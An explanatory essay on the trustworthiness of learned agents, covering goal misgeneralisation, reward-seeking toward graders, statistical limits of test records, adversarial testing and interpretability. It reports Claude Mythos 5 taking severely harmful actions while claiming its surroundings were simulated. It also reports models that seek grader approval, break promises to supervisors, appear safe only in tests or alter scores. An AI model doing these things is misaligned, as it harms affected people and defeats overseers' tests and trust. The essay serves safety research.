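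One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite clear signs that they were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of the same evidence without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to judge that the evidence came from a real system. This resembles a consistency check, but it is less strict than rotating a chessboard, because earlier context can be a legitimate reason to read evidence differently.

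It is less clear that the belief explains what the model did. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs of reality, Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged that it might cause harm but acted in much the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Analysis of its internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently acted as they did because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September because it had relied too much on the models' statements about their beliefs. It now describes their reasoning as biased towards conclusions that justified continuing the task.

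Belief and action were related differently in the other models. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete copy of the internet. It stopped when it later recognised the mistake, although it carried on in most of the researchers' replays. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised its actions. If "delusion" means a persistent false estimate that an agent acts on, the term fits the research model fairly well, but it is doubtful for Mythos 5, whose actions depended so little on the evidence.

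Anthropic found no single cause in training. Some reinforcement learning records contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common during training. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right in this test, so the result is a poor guide to what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

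### Working for the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model that judges answers. A model can earn rewards by doing what its developers want or by doing whatever it thinks the grader will reward, and the two look the same as long as the grader is right. CoinRun, the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, posed the same problem because an agent heading for the coin looked the same during training as one heading for the end of the level. To test which aim a language model was following, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what the model believed about its grader.

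They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbook passages. For one copy, these texts implied that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The grader gap is then

grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions) − rate(grader prefers loops)

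where each rate is how often that copy writes comprehensions rather than loops. If the copies do so 80 and 30 per cent of the time, for example, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model sides with users. Using two copies matters because a single one might write more comprehensions simply because its training texts mentioned them so often.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gaps stayed small when the texts instead set users against the developer's leadership or a fictional law, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

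The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. Whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded in the late version than in the early one.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit faulty rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which matched its trainers' view that it had learned to do this only weakly. The measure also correctly identified which of three authorities other models had been trained to please.

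Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means exploiting a faulty reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a game-playing agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points. It exploits the reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a language model might avoid cheating on a programming test only because a grader would probably notice. This model seeks reward but behaves as intended, so a good test result doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

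The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking comes mainly from one training run of o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This could be due to differences in the amount or kind of training, or to something peculiar to the o3 run.

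### Why varied training can spread a trait

Reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, borrows from population genetics to predict when this will happen. With GRPO, each batch of training changes a behaviour's weight by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is its average advantage over the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour in 20 per cent of attempts therefore gets ten times the push of an equally rewarding one in 2 per cent. But as the rarer behaviour spreads, π rises and so does the push. The developers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its frequency afterwards, and that adding its advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate.

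Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

For example, suppose a model divides its training equally between 100 environments. A trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in at most 1 per cent of attempts, whereas the habit of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 100 environments. With only one environment, the trick would not have this disadvantage. A simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL* also shows that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very rare at the start.

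This complicates the main remedy for the failures of game-playing agents, which is to vary the training levels. Variety helped in CoinRun because running to the right no longer earned the reward in every level. Trying to satisfy the grader earns the reward wherever there is a grader, so adding environments does not expose it. Variety should also favour useful general skills, since they too earn reward in many environments. Variety alone does not favour reward-seeking over doing the task properly. Which of the two training favours presumably depends on how often the graders reward the wrong thing.

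Narrower shortcuts can also be hard to detect. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that language models in four controlled environments learned to appear safe only in test-like situations, to overstate their confidence in their answers, or to alter a score they had access to. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common. Researchers could expose the Pong shortcut by hiding the opponent's paddle, but hiding every sign of a test from a model that can read text is harder.

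### Which faults have carried over?

Of these faults, dependence on training conditions has carried over most clearly to language-model agents. The BabyAI results show that reinforcement learning can harm performance outside those conditions, though they show this only in small models. Much stronger models show a similar reliance on familiar cues when given altered riddles, but pretraining may be the cause.

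Language-model agents are now far less helpless in unfamiliar games, and the gap between what they know and what they do seems to be shrinking too. They still sometimes fail easy questions, but now so rarely on a single try that researchers have to repeat and vary the questions to find the failures.

Reward-seeking is the most distinctive new fault, because an agent can't seek its grader's approval without some representation of the grader, which the CoinRun agent lacked. Biased reasoning about evidence is also new in form, since earlier agents gave no reasons, but Anthropic's findings don't establish that reinforcement learning produces it. Inconsistency is the hardest fault to compare between earlier agents and language-model agents. Leela's evaluation of a position should have stayed exactly the same when the board was rotated, whereas most tests of language-model agents measure wrong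 answers or changes in behaviour. For a direct comparison, researchers would need to give language-model agents tasks whose correct answers are related just as strictly, and test the agents before and after reinforcement learning.

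## What justifies trusting a learned agent?

Someone who trusts a learned agent may be relying on any of three claims: that it performs well on average under its training conditions, that it will still perform well after a particular change, or that it won't make a catastrophic error even if an opponent tries to cause one. Evidence for one claim can provide almost no support for another. For example, KataGo plays better than professionals in ordinary games but loses to a program that plays like a beginner.

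Researchers can measure an agent's average performance by running random episodes on unseen levels from the same generator. To learn how the agent copes with a change, they have to make that change, for instance by moving the coin in CoinRun. Testing the claim that an agent avoids catastrophic errors requires an active search for failures, ideally by an opponent that trains against the agent. Such a search can refute the claim but not prove it, because a better opponent may still find a failure.

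### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 episodes without a failure. If the episodes are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent, and a higher failure rate would make the record less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For n episodes without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

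At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, 10,000 uses would produce about ten failures. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 episodes are too few to show that. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 300 million test miles without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the car is worth using.

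The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. If an agent always plays a level the same way, 3,000 episodes on 100 levels amount to only 100 trials, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. Real-world failures can also cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions when self-driving test cars left autonomous mode. For two of the four companies, the monthly counts had two to three times the variance that independent events would produce.

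Pan and colleagues add that evidence of reliability holds only while the operating conditions stay materially the same. If an agent succeeds on every CoinRun level tested with the coin at the far right, those results give no upper bound on how often it will fail once the coin moves. An agent built on a language model may need to be tested again after it is given a new prompt or tool.

The limit also stops applying when an opponent chooses the conditions. Uesato and colleagues showed this with simulated humanoids that had to stand without falling. From random starting poses, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test of 3,000 episodes would almost certainly have found no falls. They then used records of earlier, less stable versions of the agent to train a second network to predict which poses lead to falls. When they repeatedly drew a batch of poses and tested the one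 with the highest predicted risk, they typically found a fall within 33 episodes. In a driving simulator, the same method found a crash in about 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

The search can also be used to estimate the ordinary failure rate. If it picks a dangerous pose ten times as often as chance would, each fall from that pose counts as a tenth of a fall. But the method assumes that earlier versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the final version. The search also drew its poses from the usual range, so it did not test the agent under new conditions.

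### Catching failures before or during use

**Held-out variations.** Tests on new levels are good at exposing memorisation, but they can miss a wrong goal. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a CoinRun agent that was trained on freshly generated levels and failed about one in 200. When other researchers moved the coin, this agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Their test used a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change, but agents trained on that version behaved the same way. Ordinary levels could not have revealed the problem, because they all have the coin at the end.

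Language-model agents need a similar variety of tests. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on customer service and on general assistant tasks such as web research. Most models coped well when tools failed or the data format changed, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Testing only for tool failures would have missed this weakness.

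**Predictions from weights.** Running an agent on hundreds of new levels takes time, so in *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) tried to predict an agent's average score on new levels from its network's weights. They trained many PPO agents, measured their scores on unseen levels, and fitted two predictors to the results. One predictor treated the weights as an image, and the other used summary statistics such as the variance of each layer's weights. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

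| Game | Weights as an image | Summary statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, a simple maze | 0.941 | 0.885 |
| CoinRun | 0.423 | 0.568 |

Even the better CoinRun predictor accounts for only about a third of the variation between agents (0.568² = 0.32). It might help to rank a large group of agents, but it is too weak to justify using any one of them. The CoinRun agents had trained for just 150,000 steps on 20 levels, so the result may not carry over to strong agents. The unseen levels came from the usual generator, so a high predicted score would not show how an agent would behave if the coin were moved.

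The researchers also added the predicted score to PPO's training objective. Agents could have learned to raise this prediction without performing better, but their actual scores on new levels also rose.

**Uncertainty signals.** An agent that could detect when it was likely to fail could stop or ask for help. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence after every task, then measured two properties of the ratings. Calibration is how closely the agent's reported confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination is the share of pairs, each made up of one success and one failure, in which the agent was more confident about the success. An agent that succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish its successes from its failures.

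Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A user who wants to know which answers to check needs discrimination, so the improvement in calibration is only partly reassuring. The results also depend on the answer key, because an agent that is confidently right appears overconfident when the key is wrong. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 customer service tasks, and the models looked better calibrated once the researchers removed them.

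A game-playing agent's learned model and its value estimates tend to disagree more on unfamiliar levels, but nobody has shown how well this disagreement predicts individual failures. An agent's confidence is least useful against an opponent who exploits situations it misjudges. KataGo, for example, gives itself a high chance of winning until shortly before it loses its ring of stones.

**Inspection of internal features.** Hilton and colleagues searched their CoinRun network for features, patterns of activity that respond to particular objects and raise or lower the value estimate (roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level). They found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws (stationary obstacles), which let them explain some errors. Once, the value estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step because the network had misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

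They checked their interpretation of the features by editing the network's weights to remove the effect of one feature at a time. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that the agent failed, broken down by what it hit.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
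| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent hit far more buzzsaws and hardly affected anything else, so the researchers had identified the feature's function correctly. But the agent hit two and a half times as many buzzsaws when they were invisible as it did when the feature was removed. The network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the inspection had missed.

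Inspecting the agent also failed to reveal that it had learned the wrong goal. In ordinary levels, the coin appeared to raise the agent's value estimate, which suggests that the agent had learned to pursue coins. When other researchers repeated the analysis with the coin in a different place, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. As with misleading importance maps, the remedy is to change the game and check whether the explanation still holds.

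Inspection also seems to work best on agents that generalise well, where it is least needed. Two researchers judged what share of features they could interpret in networks trained on different numbers of levels. The share ranged from 4 to 53 per cent for networks trained on 100 levels, and from 70 to 96 per cent for those trained on 100,000, which also completed 99 per cent of new levels. These judgements were subjective, and for one network the two researchers gave 52.5 and 8.75 per cent. In later studies of maze and Sokoban agents, researchers redirected the agent's behaviour by changing its network's internal activity, which is stronger evidence for an interpretation than a label is. But these studies don't measure how often inspection catches failures in advance.

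### Would coherent values rule out hidden aims?

An agent might behave well in training only so that its developers will release it with its aims intact, and tests could miss this. According to an informal argument from AI safety research, training could work against such an agent if its values have to be coherent with its choices.

Suppose an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βV), where V is the value of the result and β sets how strongly the agent favours higher values. Its values are coherent if the value of each state equals the average value of the possible results, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose also that the agent cares only about which version of itself its developers release, and values one version at 1 and the other at 0. With β = 1, it picks the version it prefers with probability e / (1 + e), or about 0.73, so if its values are coherent, it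 values its current state at about 0.73.

The developers then lower β to 0.5 during training, which makes the agent's choices more random. The probability falls to 0.62, but the agent still expects 0.73, so it overestimates its control over its own future. Its values can't be coherent under both settings. The argument's proposer conjectures that training would therefore weaken hidden aims of this kind relative to other influences on the agent's behaviour. An agent that cares about what happens in training would avoid the contradiction, because training can correct its estimates.

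The example is sound, but the conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The agent must predict the results of its actions perfectly, and its values must stay coherent with β = 1 while it acts with β = 0.5. Training normally fits values to the choices an agent makes, which would remove the mismatch. Developers could train with one setting and then switch, but the values would be only approximately coherent. They would be least reliable in states the agent had rarely visited before the switch, and a deceptive agent might recognise those states and behave differently in them.

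The proposer replies that small errors don't matter, because the estimate of 0.73 would still be above 0.62 if it were off by 0.1. This reply works for small errors, but the errors could be large in rare states. Lowering β also makes choices more random, which would disrupt any useful skill that takes many good moves in a row, so developers may not be able to lower it far enough.

Coherence also can't supply information that training lacks. If training covered every state and rewarded each one correctly, coherence would determine all the values and rule out a hidden aim. The risk is in states that training did not cover, where an agent's values can agree with each other and still be wrong.

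### What would make agents more trustworthy?

Fluri and colleagues regard inconsistency as "a major barrier to placing trust" in models that make critical decisions. In one test, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model, whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 defendants. They also asked it about the same defendants with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the real record but did not refuse it on a worse one.

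How much an inconsistency matters depends on what the user needs. Rotating the board rarely changes Leela's evaluations much. The exceptions don't stop Leela from beating people on average, but they do show that it sometimes makes serious errors.

Another view is that training agents on more varied experience will remove these faults. The CoinRun results support this view, since Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both got agents to pursue the wrong goal less often by varying the coin's position. The nine-round defence of KataGo is evidence against it, since newly trained opponents still found rings that the program misjudged.

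A stronger version holds that a sufficiently capable agent will automatically be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of an agent that never fails, but argue that the claim is no help with agents that still do. Of two agents that succeed on 60 per cent of tasks, one might always fail the same tasks while the other fails different ones each time. Users can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but they can't do this with the second. Across 24 months of model releases, the researchers found only small gains in overall reliability, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

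However, their newest models were GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored almost as well on Humanity's First Exam when it had to answer correctly on all four attempts as it did on a single attempt. This suggests that consistency can improve with capability after all, although the exam's questions involve no actions.

Some researchers would instead build in more of the structure that people use to understand a scene, such as objects and causes. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) describes an agent whose world model estimates which parts of the environment affect which others. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, the model faced more difficult ones. Its reconstructions of the screen included newly introduced enemies, while those of the comparison models did not. This is evidence of better perception, although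 an agent can represent an enemy and still run into it. Object masks had a similar benefit in Pong but hid the river in River Raid, so the benefit of built-in structure depends on whether designers have correctly judged what matters.

**Robustness as a separate goal.** Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes that even a highly successful agent can have a lasting weakness that almost never shows in ordinary use. In one of his examples, an opponent with a copy of the agent's program predicts which of two boxes the agent will choose, then puts a loss of $1 in that box and a gain of $3 in the other. An agent that ignores the prediction expects to gain $1 on average, because the two boxes are worth $2 in total, so it keeps playing and loses every time.

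Casper's argument is theoretical, but KataGo is a real case, because its opponent also used a copy of its network to predict its moves. If such weaknesses don't show up in ordinary play, training for ordinary play does little to remove them. Developers then have to search for them deliberately and may have to accept a drawback, as when the nine-round defence made KataGo weaker in normal games. This view is best supported where opponents are a real threat. Elsewhere, more varied training may be a better use of the same effort.

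### Human experts and rare errors

A common reply is that human experts are inconsistent too, so it is unfair to demand perfect consistency from a machine. A fair comparison with Leela would need to measure how often one expert contradicts himself on equivalent cases, but the following evidence shows only that people disagree and make mistakes. Fluri and colleagues note that people disagree about the right decision in legal cases, and that appeal courts exist partly for this reason. Casper points out that people can also fall for inputs designed to fool them. In Humanity's First Exam, people answered about 9 per cent of supposedly easy questions wrongly.

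Even if the rates were equal, the errors could have different consequences. Two doctors with different training may make different mistakes, so a second opinion is useful. Copies of one agent share their weaknesses, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. If two independent checkers each miss 1 per cent of errors, both will miss the same error only 0.01 per cent of the time, but two copies of one model could do so close to 1 per cent of the time. An opponent can also practise against a copy of an agent thousands of times in private, then use what works against every other copy. The same trick can keep working against a fixed version of KataGo, because it can't learn from a loss between games as a person can.

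A rough measure of risk is the probability of a failure multiplied by the average harm it causes. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent is excellent for a chess program, which loses at most one game per failure, but unacceptable for an agent that can delete a company's records and performs 10,000 tasks a month. The average can also hide the worst cases, since most failures may be harmless and a few disastrous, which is why Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score.

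Rare errors matter less when a person reviews each action before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant, though not an acceptable autonomous system. Review helps only if the reviewer can recognise the mistake. An amateur can see that KataGo's ring of stones is in danger, but few people could spot an ordinary misjudgement by a program that plays better than any human.
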